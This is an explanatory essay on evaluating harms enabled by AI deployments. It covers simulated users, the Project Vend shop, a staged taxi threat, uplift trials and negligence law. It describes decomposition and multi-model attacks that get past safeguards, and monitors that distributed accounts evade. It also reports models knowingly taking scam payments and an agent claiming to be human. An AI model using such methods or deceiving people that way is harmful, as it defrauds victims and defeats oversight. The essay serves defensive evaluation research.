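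The agent's job was easier with simulated people. It succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with real people. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study improved some of its habits but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other.

*ORBIT* (2026) deals with one of these habits by instructing its simulated customers to give a piece of information only when the agent asks for it. Fraudsters also hold back information, so the same instruction would suit a simulated landlord who doesn't want to mention the other five applicants.

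The choice of simulator matters as well. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. They measured the mismatch with a calibration error:

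*E* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with real people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated people, and *wᵢ* is the share of the human attempts made at that level. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States. At a moderate level, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with the American participants. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an ordinary average, so the averages over all six levels, 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with the American participants, differed by only 4.8 percentage points, while *E* was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because the simulated rates came from only five runs per task.

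The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Scenarios should therefore vary the victims as well as the wrongdoers. For example, a passenger may wait longer for help if remote staff have trouble understanding them.

Both studies tested ordinary customer service, so neither shows how well an AI model imitates a criminal. A simulated fraudster who is too polite and explains too much might give himself away and make the agent look safer than it is, while one who never gets tired or frightened might make it look more dangerous. Until someone compares simulated fraudsters with real ones, evaluators can't tell whether these tests overstate or understate the danger.

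Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated people for broad comparisons, then having real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For enabled harm, the real people should include experienced fraud investigators or security testers. If a different agent is safest in the tests with real people, evaluators shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

### The simulated shop and the real one

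Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has had AI models run a shop both in simulation and in reality. In the simulation, Vending-Bench, a model orders stock and sets prices for a vending machine. The software company IntuitionLabs reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human. Some runs still went badly wrong, especially long ones.

The real version was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes instructions that told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who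 could message the agent on Slack, according to Anthropic.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic says mischievous employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. According to IntuitionLabs, one customer got discounts and free cubes by claiming to be a "legal influencer".

The original simulation could not have produced these losses, because a formula set how much its customers bought, based on things like the price, the weather and the day of the week. Those customers couldn't ask for a discount or tell a colleague that asking had worked. Only the office trial tested whether a model could run a shop while people took advantage of it.

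Customers can't be blamed for the whole difference in profit, because the best simulated results came from other models and the real shop sold different goods in a different market. Some of the problems had also appeared in the simulation. Its models sometimes lost track of what they were doing in long runs, and the agent in the office at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave the agent an AI manager, among other changes. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though it describes the manager's results as mixed. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the figures don't show which of them helped. A later version of Andon Labs' business simulation includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent.

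The employees in Project Vend played their tricks for fun, and Anthropic lost some money and metal cubes. People who wanted the money might have been more persistent, or might have kept a trick secret so they could reuse it.

### A worked scenario: strangers follow a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi picks up a woman outside a bar at night, and two strangers follow in their own car. The taxi makes no driving errors, but by taking her home it lets the strangers find out where she lives. When it stops on her quiet street, they pull up and walk towards her.

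Evaluators could stage this on a closed track with a made-up address. They would first write down what each person wants, knows and may do:

| Person | Aim | Knowledge | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger (user) | Get home safely | Notices the other car after its third matching turn | Call for help, change the destination, stay inside |
| Strangers (outsiders) | Stay within arm's reach of her for ten seconds | The taxi gives way to people and has no driver | Follow, park, walk up to the taxi, but touch nothing |
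| Remote staff (working for the owner) | Help the passenger | Only what she and the cameras tell them | Speak to her, redirect the taxi, call a pretend police line |

The actors playing strangers should stay for five minutes whatever the staff say. Real attackers might run away when a voice from the car announces that the police are coming, but an actor can only guess whether they would. If the actors left when they felt deterred, the results would depend on those guesses. With a fixed stay, the test measures how long the passenger is within reach of someone who isn't deterred.

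The evaluators then change one factor at a time:

| Version | Driver | Staff answer after | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 10 seconds | Clear |
| Driver present | Human | 10 seconds | Clear |
| Help delayed | None | 90 seconds | Clear |
| Exit blocked | None | 10 seconds | Strangers' car is in the way |
| Delayed and blocked | None | 90 seconds | Strangers' car is in the way |

The last version both delays help from the taxi's staff and blocks its exit, because each problem may make the other worse. Suppose the passenger is within reach for 20 seconds in the reference version, 30 seconds when only help is delayed and 100 seconds when only the exit is blocked. Adding the two increases to the reference figure gives 20 + 10 + 80, or 110 seconds. If the passenger is within reach for 300 seconds in the combined version, the other 190 come from the combination, and separate tests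 would have missed them. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because delayed help matters much less when the taxi can leave.

The version with a driver needs perhaps ten different drivers. One might drive away at once, while another might insist that the passenger get out and pay. If evaluators tested only the first, the driverless taxi would compare badly with an unusually good driver. Everything else, including the route, the lighting and the strangers' instructions, should stay the same.

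In each run, the evaluators should record:

- how many seconds a stranger spends within arm's reach of the passenger, and whether a door or window is open at the time
- how long staff take to answer, and how long they take to understand that someone is following her
- whether the taxi continues to her address after she has reported the other car
- how close the taxi comes to anyone outside, and at what speed, when it tries to leave
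- whether the pretend police line receives the correct location

They should also stage an innocent version in which the people behind are friends on their way to the same party. A system that calls the police every time would do well in every other version but would be a nuisance on real roads.

The results would show how well the deployment protects a passenger once strangers have decided to follow her, but not how many strangers would decide against following her if they saw a driver.

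### Staging threats without causing harm

Frightening someone without their agreement can cause lasting distress, so an independent ethics committee should review the test plan first. Trained actors who know the plan should play the passenger and the strangers. Anyone must be able to stop the run with an agreed word, and the organisers should talk to everyone afterwards and offer support to those who need it.

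Actors don't behave exactly like frightened passengers, who might forget where the help button is. Evaluators can study such reactions in a milder test, for example by asking volunteers to get help quickly while they watch a recording from inside the taxi. The volunteers should know beforehand that the recording shows a threat. People who have experienced an attack may prefer not to take part, and they shouldn't have to explain why.

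Remote staff are harder to test fairly because they will answer faster than usual if they know when a drill starts. The company could ask them to agree in advance to unannounced drills over the next few months, and promise not to discipline anyone for the results. It would also need enough other staff on duty so that a drill never delays help for a real passenger.

Safety measures can change a test's results, as they did in Soni and Fox's study when pedestrians deliberately tested the operator. The taxi still needs an emergency stop, but the actors should follow set distances and speeds instead of testing whether someone will press it.

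The organisers must also protect people who never agreed to take part. A passer-by who sees two men surround a taxi may call the police or try to intervene, so it makes sense to use a closed track and warn the local police. Software tests can also affect outsiders. The false warning in *Agents of Chaos* went to real inboxes, and Ash had already named six researchers in public. In a similar test, evaluators could redirect all outgoing messages to accounts they control, but they would not see how real recipients respond.

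Evaluators should publish what they measured without giving attackers instructions. For example, they can report that a blocked taxi left its passenger within an attacker's reach for five minutes, but tell only the company where the other car had to be to trap the taxi.

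## Measuring misuse of what an agent produces

Evaluators watch the harm happen in a staged taxi test, but when someone misuses an agent's work, the harm usually happens later and somewhere else, as when the fraudulent landlord collects his six deposits. Evaluators can try to recognise such misuse from a user's requests, or run trials to measure how much the agent helps. They can compare the results with the misuse AI companies find on their own services.

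### Harmless requests that add up

Many misuse tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request, but a careful wrongdoer can avoid making one. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse, gives the example of someone who asks for a login form in one conversation and for code that sends email in another. Honest programmers routinely ask for both, but the two pieces of code together could help someone steal passwords.

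*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, in which one message is enough to achieve a harmful aim, from decomposition attacks, in which several messages achieve the aim together but no single one is enough. A judge that examines each message separately could catch every case of direct harm and still miss every decomposition attack.

In a similar real case, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. One person died and seven were injured. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that he had not directly asked ChatGPT how to build a bomb. One of his questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

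The landlord is even harder to catch, because he doesn't need to combine anything. He asks for one sound agreement, changes the names himself, and sends it to six people. If he asked for six agreements, the service might notice that they were all for the same flat.

### Models that are safe alone but not together

A wrongdoer can also divide a harmful task between several AI models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that developers who test each model separately will miss this kind of misuse. A strong model can do the hard part of the task but refuses if it recognises the purpose, while a weak model with few safeguards agrees to almost anything but often can't do the hard part. The wrongdoer gives the difficult, innocent-looking part to the strong model and the easy, openly malicious part to the weak one. The strong model never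 produces anything harmful, and its safeguards work as intended.

In one experiment, the task was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone. Jones and colleagues then paired it with five weak models on 300 of these tasks:

| Weak model | Best result with the weak model only | Result with Claude 3 Opus as well |
|---|---|---|
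| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The rise from 3% to 43% is the paper's main result, but the gain depended heavily on which models were paired, and with Mixtral it was only 6 percentage points. Splitting the task and giving both parts to the same model hardly helped, so most of the gain came from combining two models.

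All these models are now obsolete, and GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the programs. The argument still holds as long as the strongest models have good safeguards and weaker ones don't.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea on newer models. They had found that existing misuse tests were often too easy, because a web search or an unguarded model could solve them. Other tests were so mild that even well-guarded models answered them. Starting with 4,800 questions written by an AI model, they kept 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and guarded models refused, but that strong models without such safeguards could answer. They then measured

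uplift = *a* − *w*

where *a* is the share of questions that an attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and *w* is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone.

GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. When a weak model broke each question into innocent-looking pieces and combined GPT-5's replies, 50.6% of the answers were correct. But the questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would get some of them right, and answering them is much easier than carrying out an attack.

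### Tracking users instead of requests

If the harm comes from several requests combined, a provider has to look at them together. Brown and colleagues tested whether this works. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard detector that read requests one at a time scored 0.60 on the broken-up questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards.

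A larger detector scored 0.71 when it evaluated requests separately and 0.86 when it evaluated each user's most suspicious requests together. Even then, users could increase the number of false alarms by hiding their harmful requests among many innocent ones.

This method also assumes that each wrongdoer uses a single account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a standard monitor caught attacks spread over many accounts about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. A monitor that compared accounts detected the distributed attacks sooner.

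*Magnet* keeps a running list of what each user has obtained across conversations. The login form and the email code then appear together, even if the user asked for them weeks apart.

Evaluators also have to decide when a warning counts. A monitor that flagged every user at their first message would catch every wrongdoer but be useless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore counts a warning as correct only if it comes within a set window, and gives no credit for earlier ones.

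### Scoring the harm instead of the refusal

Another way to test for misuse is to simulate the victim and see whether they lose money. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play the seller in a common online scam, in which a buyer pays for delivery of a free item that doesn't exist. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers, who ranged from trusting to guarded.

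Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. In 133 of those 737, the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment, far less than a human fraudster's time would cost.

Several models played the seller but protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. A test that counted only refusals as safe would have marked these models as unsafe.

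The main weakness is that the same model played both seller and buyer, and simulated customers can behave very differently from real ones. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, used real people. Participants chatted for seven days with an AI partner and a human partner, and 46% then complied with the AI partner's request and 18% with the human's. These percentages are rough because there were only 22 participants, but they suggest that AI models can build trust at least as well as some people can.

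### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures whether people do better with an AI system than without it, which none of these experiments does. Researchers design it much like a trial of a new medicine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025.

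Researchers first choose participants who resemble the people they worry about. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could help beginners, so they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The results may not apply to trained biologists, who would ask better questions and spot more of the AI's mistakes.

A computer program then randomly assigned participants to two groups. If participants had chosen their own group, people who were more confident or better with technology might have picked the AI group, and nobody could have separated the effect of those traits from the effect of the AI.

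The control group had the tools a beginner would ordinarily use, such as search engines, textbooks and videos. The other group had these and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI services on the control group's devices, but four of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them from the analysis didn't change the conclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of AI use by a control group among the main threats to such trials, because it makes the two groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

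Researchers should also choose the outcome measure in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the most striking result. In this study, the measure was whether a participant completed three core laboratory tasks, which together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

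Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79

People in the AI group succeeded about a fifth less often, but if one more of them had finished, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. The results are therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

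### What the biology trials found

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly all the sessions, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if AI made no difference. Many researchers would accept that as evidence, but the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a stricter limit of 0.5% for new claims. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more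 people in the AI group than in the control group reached the step.

The models ran without their usual safety filters, so those filters don't explain the small effect. Participants' inexperience with AI might explain it, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

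AI makes a much bigger difference when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better on their own than novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting as much out of the models as they could have.

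*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from studies as different as on-screen tests and laboratory trials, so these results do not show that AI is five times more useful on a screen than in a laboratory. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

Some tasks are too dangerous to carry out even in a trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, therefore had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked without an AI model, one used the model from the start, and one planned without it before using it to revise the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Comparing the groups distinguishes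 help with creating a plan from help with improving one.

Gupta and colleagues, five of whom work at Amazon, decided beforehand that material uplift meant a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met that threshold. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers tested it again. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores depend on the experts' judgement of what would have worked.

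A large uplift at one stage may not increase the final harm by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. A person who can do the laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid getting caught.

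### A cyber trial that aged within months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned a similar trial for cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use leading AI models.

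Most differences in how many people completed a whole attack were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, so AI may have helped them more with starting than with finishing.

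The same research group then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the person running it did little except deal with programs that had frozen. The two reports came out within a month of each other, and the second showed that the first was a poor guide to what a novice could do by then.

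The retest had no human participants to compare, so it doesn't give an uplift figure. The targets also had no defenders to notice the attack and respond. But the trial had measured how well people use a chatbot's advice, and a novice's lack of skill matters much less when an agent can do most of the work itself.

Uplift trials will probably always lag behind the models. AI companies released four new leading models while the biology trial was running, according to one of the researchers in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The same account proposes running trials about every six months, with quicker automated tests in between. That schedule may still be too slow, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

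Researchers could save time by reusing the same tasks. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials, describes standard task libraries as one emerging solution. The second cyber study was quick partly because the challenges already existed. Each result should carry the date and version of the models, because a finding such as "AI gives novices little help" may no longer be true a year later.

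### What AI companies find on their own services

AI companies also report misuse they discover. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world. According to the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, the attackers' software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The company estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, although only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

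In 2025, OpenAI reported that people had used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and interview answers, which honest applicants also request. Like the tenancy agreement, these documents caused harm only when someone used them to deceive.

Brown and colleagues write in the same paper that, by May 2026, AI developers, security specialists and government agencies were reporting more misuse of agents, including large-scale cyberattacks and surveillance for authoritarian governments.

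Most trials study one beginner working alone with a chatbot, while the attackers in Anthropic's report were organised and ran agents against many targets at once. The agents may have helped them mainly by increasing the number of targets each person could attack, and a trial that only records whether someone completes a single task would miss this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a small improvement can matter more in their hands.

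The reports are strong evidence that such misuse happens, but a company can only report what it detects on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. Suppose 20 hacking groups and 20,000 dishonest landlords misuse a service in one year. If the company catches half the hacking groups and one in a thousand landlords, it finds ten hacking groups and 20 landlords. It might publish only the hacking cases because they are more serious, and readers could easily conclude that fraud was rare.

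These reports don't cover misuse of models that people run on their own computers. Companies also have mixed motives for publishing them. A report can warn other defenders and show that the company is vigilant, but it can also advertise the model's capabilities or embarrass the company.

The reports also omit what the wrongdoers would have achieved without the AI. An attacker who used an agent for 90% of the work may have been able to do the same work by other means.

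### Whether the wrongdoer could have used something else

Developers often argue that people could do the same harm without their products. A determined fraudster can copy a tenancy agreement from a website, and a determined hacker can use another model. This is a serious objection, because a deployment that gives people only what they already have enables very little harm. But another tool might not have worked as well, and someone less determined might not have bothered to use it.

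A trial with only an internet control group can't settle the question. If people do better with the tested model than with a search engine, a different AI model might have helped them just as much. Adding a third group solves this problem. Here are some invented results:

| Group | Tools | Share who finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Search engines, videos and templates | 10% |
| Other AI | The same, plus the best freely available model | 22% |
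| Tested agent | All of these, plus the agent being tested | 25% |

AI in general adds up to 15 percentage points, but the tested agent accounts for only 3 of them, so the objection would be largely right. It would be wrong if 60% of the last group had finished.

The last group must have both the freely available model and the tested agent. Jones and colleagues showed that a well-guarded model can be most useful to a wrongdoer in combination with a weaker one, and a trial that allowed only one model at a time would miss this. The researchers should also record how long people took, how much they spent and how many gave up, because a tool that saves a determined person ten hours may allow someone who would otherwise have quit to finish.

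At least one developer has used other AI models as the baseline for measuring risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses whether Reflection's open model adds risk beyond what comparable open models already pose. For biological weapons, Reflection ran the same automated tests on its model and twelve other open models. The tests had no human participants, so they compare the models' capabilities but don't measure how much each model helps a person.

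The comparison also becomes less demanding over time, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, keep improving. AISI tested two leading ones on cyber tasks, and they matched the best closed models from four months earlier, according to The Decoder. A closed model that gives attackers a large advantage in January may therefore give them almost none by June.

If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, the comparisons can miss a large cumulative increase. For example, if each new model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, the rate is 30 points higher after ten releases, but each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little. Researchers should therefore also keep the group with ordinary tools, to measure how much AI models have added in total.

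Researchers could run such a trial for the tenancy fraud without asking anyone to plan a crime, because a dishonest landlord needs the same document as an honest one. Volunteers would draft a real agreement using a template website, a freely available model or the agent, and a lawyer would check the results. If the template takes five minutes and the agent takes four, the agent adds little to that part of the fraud. It might add much more by answering six applicants' questions in a language the landlord doesn't speak, which the researchers would need to test separately.

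## Deciding whether a harm counts when another person commits it

Suppose a trial shows that the document agent saved the fraudulent landlord several hours of work. The agent's developer can still object to counting the fraud in any safety score. The landlord chose to steal, and the agent had no information about his plan. It wrote the same agreement it would have written for an honest customer.

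Many people share the intuition behind this objection. For example, a hire-car firm doesn't become dangerous because a bank robber drives off in one of its cars. According to the law review article *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, first-year law students typically start out doubting that anyone should be liable for carelessness when someone else's crime is the immediate cause of the harm.

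A score that included other people's crimes could also mislead engineers. The same agent would score worse in a city with more fraud. If the score got worse, the engineers couldn't tell whether they had introduced a fault or a gang had discovered the service. The easiest way to improve the score might be to turn away customers who looked suspicious, most of whom would be honest, just as a taxi company could improve its score by staying out of poor neighbourhoods.

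The objection is right about the blame, and it gives good reasons not to use a combined score. But it doesn't justify leaving the fraud out of the evaluation.

### Cause, blame and prevention

The objection treats three questions as one: whether the deployment contributed to the harm, who is to blame for it, and whether anyone could reasonably have prevented it. The answers can differ:

| Event | Did the deployment contribute? | Who is to blame? | What might prevent the next one? |
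|---|---|---|---|
| The car fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her | Yes | The company, if it was careless | Better detection |
| A man stops the car and robs the passenger | Probably, if a driver would have deterred him or driven off | The robber | A safe way for the car to leave, or faster help |
| The landlord takes six deposits | Perhaps a little | The landlord | A check by a bank or letting website |
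| The agent obeys planted text and sends out its owner's files | Yes | The attacker, and perhaps the developer | Better resistance to such text, or less access to files |

Even if the robber is entirely to blame and a court can punish him, the company is in the best position to prevent another robbery because it can redesign the car.

Waymo's crash figures already include injuries caused by drunk drivers, and readers don't take those entries as blaming Waymo. If another person's guilt justified leaving out a harm, Waymo would have to remove those crashes too, and its figures would show less about what happens to its passengers.

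Evaluators should therefore report enabled harm beside own-error harm, without adding them together. Here are invented results for two versions of an agent, each tested in 1,000 runs:

| Version | Own error only | Enabled harm only | Both | All harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| New | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

The separate columns show that the engineers fixed most of the agent's own errors, while the people in the scenarios found more ways to exploit it. You can't see these changes in the total. The "both" column is for events such as prompt injections, which need an attacker and a mistake by the agent.

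The enabled-harm figure applies to a particular deployment, so evaluators should report the place and the exposure with it. A developer could then show that its agent's own errors are equally rare in two cities, even if fraud is more common in one of them.

If nobody has tested for enabled harm, the column should read "not tested" rather than zero, because a zero would look like a good result. Li and colleagues warn readers of their survey that "absence of evaluation is not evidence of safety."

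### How negligence law treats another person's crime

Courts have dealt with this objection for decades, because people whose carelessness made a crime possible often argue that only the criminal is responsible. To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the injury.

American courts often turn to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, though it isn't binding until a court adopts it. Section 302B covers whether someone was careless in the first place. Under it, an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that another person will deliberately cause harm, even by committing a crime.

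The official comments narrow this rule considerably. Veljacic explains in *Adgar v. Dinsmore* that the rule generally applies when the defendant has a special responsibility towards the victim, or when the defendant's own act created a "recognizable high degree of risk" of such a crime. Under the comments, courts should weigh that risk against the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. They should consider what the defendant knew about the wrongdoer, how tempting the opportunity was, how serious the harm might be, whether someone else was likely to prevent it, and how burdensome precautions would have been.

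Sections 448 and 449 concern crimes that follow someone's carelessness. Such a crime is an intervening act, and the court must decide whether it is also a superseding cause, which relieves the careless person of liability. Under section 448 it usually is, unless that person realised, or should have realised, that they might be creating an opportunity for such a crime and that somebody might take it.

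Section 449 covers conduct that was careless because a crime was likely. A night watchman who leaves the gate open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the gate was there to keep burglars out. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, similarly excuses only defendants who could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would likely exploit the situation to commit this type of act.

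### Cars stolen with their keys inside

The law is hard to apply even to simple cases. When an owner leaves the keys in a car and a thief then injures someone with it, some courts have held the owner liable and others have not.

Mary Stanley left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. In *Richards v. Stanley*, Traynor (1954) wrote for the Supreme Court of California that she had no duty to protect the motorcyclist from the thief's driving. He reasoned that the law lets people lend their cars to anyone they have no reason to think incompetent, even though they know the borrower will drive. Stanley had only created a risk that someone else would drive her car.

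Part of the court's reasoning was that California limited what owners had to pay if a borrower caused a crash. A duty to guard against thieves would therefore have made an owner whose car was stolen liable for more than one who had lent it. This might be a good reason not to make Stanley pay, but it has no bearing on whether the key helped the thief.

The Supreme Court of California soon said the ruling applied "in the absence of special circumstances", and ten years later it found such circumstances in a case about a stolen truck. Employees of a roofing contractor had left the partly loaded two-ton truck unlocked, with its keys inside, in a "skid row" area. A thief took it and injured a man and his son. The court held the truck's owner liable, according to *Negligence*, a law review note on the case.

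Courts in Washington state have drawn a similar line. *Tae Kim v. Budget Rent A Car Systems, Inc* (Madsen, 2001) held that a rental company owed no duty to a person injured by a thief who had stolen one of its cars with the keys inside. But an appeals court later found a duty where a bus driver got off and left the engine running while a passenger on board was shouting and hitting the windows. The passenger then drove the 14-ton bus into several cars.

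*Adgar v. Dinsmore*, decided in 2023, was closer to the bus case. A water company's employee allegedly left a truck running with its door open and then, moments later, walked past a man who seemed drunk and was failing to get into another car. About a minute later the man stole the truck, and soon drove it head-on into Paul Adgar's car. The company's superintendent said nothing like this had happened in its 75 years. Veljacic nevertheless recognised a "very narrow duty" not to leave a vehicle like that when someone nearby might foreseeably steal it. A jury still had to decide whether the duty covered what happened to Adgar.

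Legislation can also change the result. In an Illinois case described in *Is an Automobile Owner Who Leaves His Keys in the Ignition Liable*, a taxi driver left his cab with the engine running. Illinois had a law against leaving keys in unattended vehicles, and Traynor notes that the state's highest court read that law as protecting people whom thieves might injure.

### What evaluators can learn from these cases

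Courts can hold a defendant responsible for a harm even when another person's crime caused it. To decide, they look at how strong the temptation was, who was nearby and what the defendant could have known. An evaluator can specify all of these in a scenario.

Courts also distinguish two meanings of "cause". In the Connecticut Supreme Court case *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019), two teenagers stole a taxi whose driver had left the key in the ignition, then hit a woman on the pavement. Leaving the key there was a cause in fact, because the teenagers would not have stolen the taxi otherwise. But a harm's causes in fact go back indefinitely, so courts also test for proximate cause by asking whether the harm was of the same general kind as the risk that made the act careless.

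Jurors can find these tests confusing. The jury in *Snell* decided that the driver's carelessness was a proximate cause of the injuries, but that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created. The court ruled that the two answers contradicted each other and ordered a new trial. An AI judge would probably struggle too if its instructions only asked whether the agent was "responsible", so evaluators should ask separately about cause, error and foreseeability.

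Blame and prevention should also be measured separately, as the Supreme Court of Canada's *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018) illustrates. Two teenagers who had been drinking took an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, and the passenger suffered a severe brain injury. The jury assigned 37% of the responsibility to the garage; 30% to the driver's mother, who had supplied some of the alcohol; 23% to the driver; and 10% to the passenger.

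These shares add up to 100% because they divide responsibility for a single injury, but the effects of different precautions can add up to more. Locking the car might have prevented the whole injury, and so might keeping the alcohol away from the boys. An engineer who assumed that a lock would have prevented only 37% of the harm would badly underestimate its effect.

The Supreme Court overturned, by seven votes to two, the finding that the garage was liable. The majority held that the garage should have foreseen a theft, but that there was no evidence it should also have foreseen unsafe driving. The ruling does not change how effective a lock would have been.

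Evaluators should use foreseeability differently from courts. It may be unfair to make a company pay for a crime that nobody could have predicted, but an evaluator should still record it to help developers predict similar crimes. Engineering standards already call for developers to consider foreseeable misuse.

Negligence law might treat the two running cases differently. The woman in the taxi is the company's passenger, and American law has traditionally given businesses that carry the public a special responsibility for their passengers. People have also harassed passengers in blocked driverless taxis since at least 2024, so the company could hardly call the robbery unforeseeable. The six applicants have no such relationship with the document service, and nearly all its agreements are harmless. Their claim would probably be weaker, but an evaluator should look for both harms.

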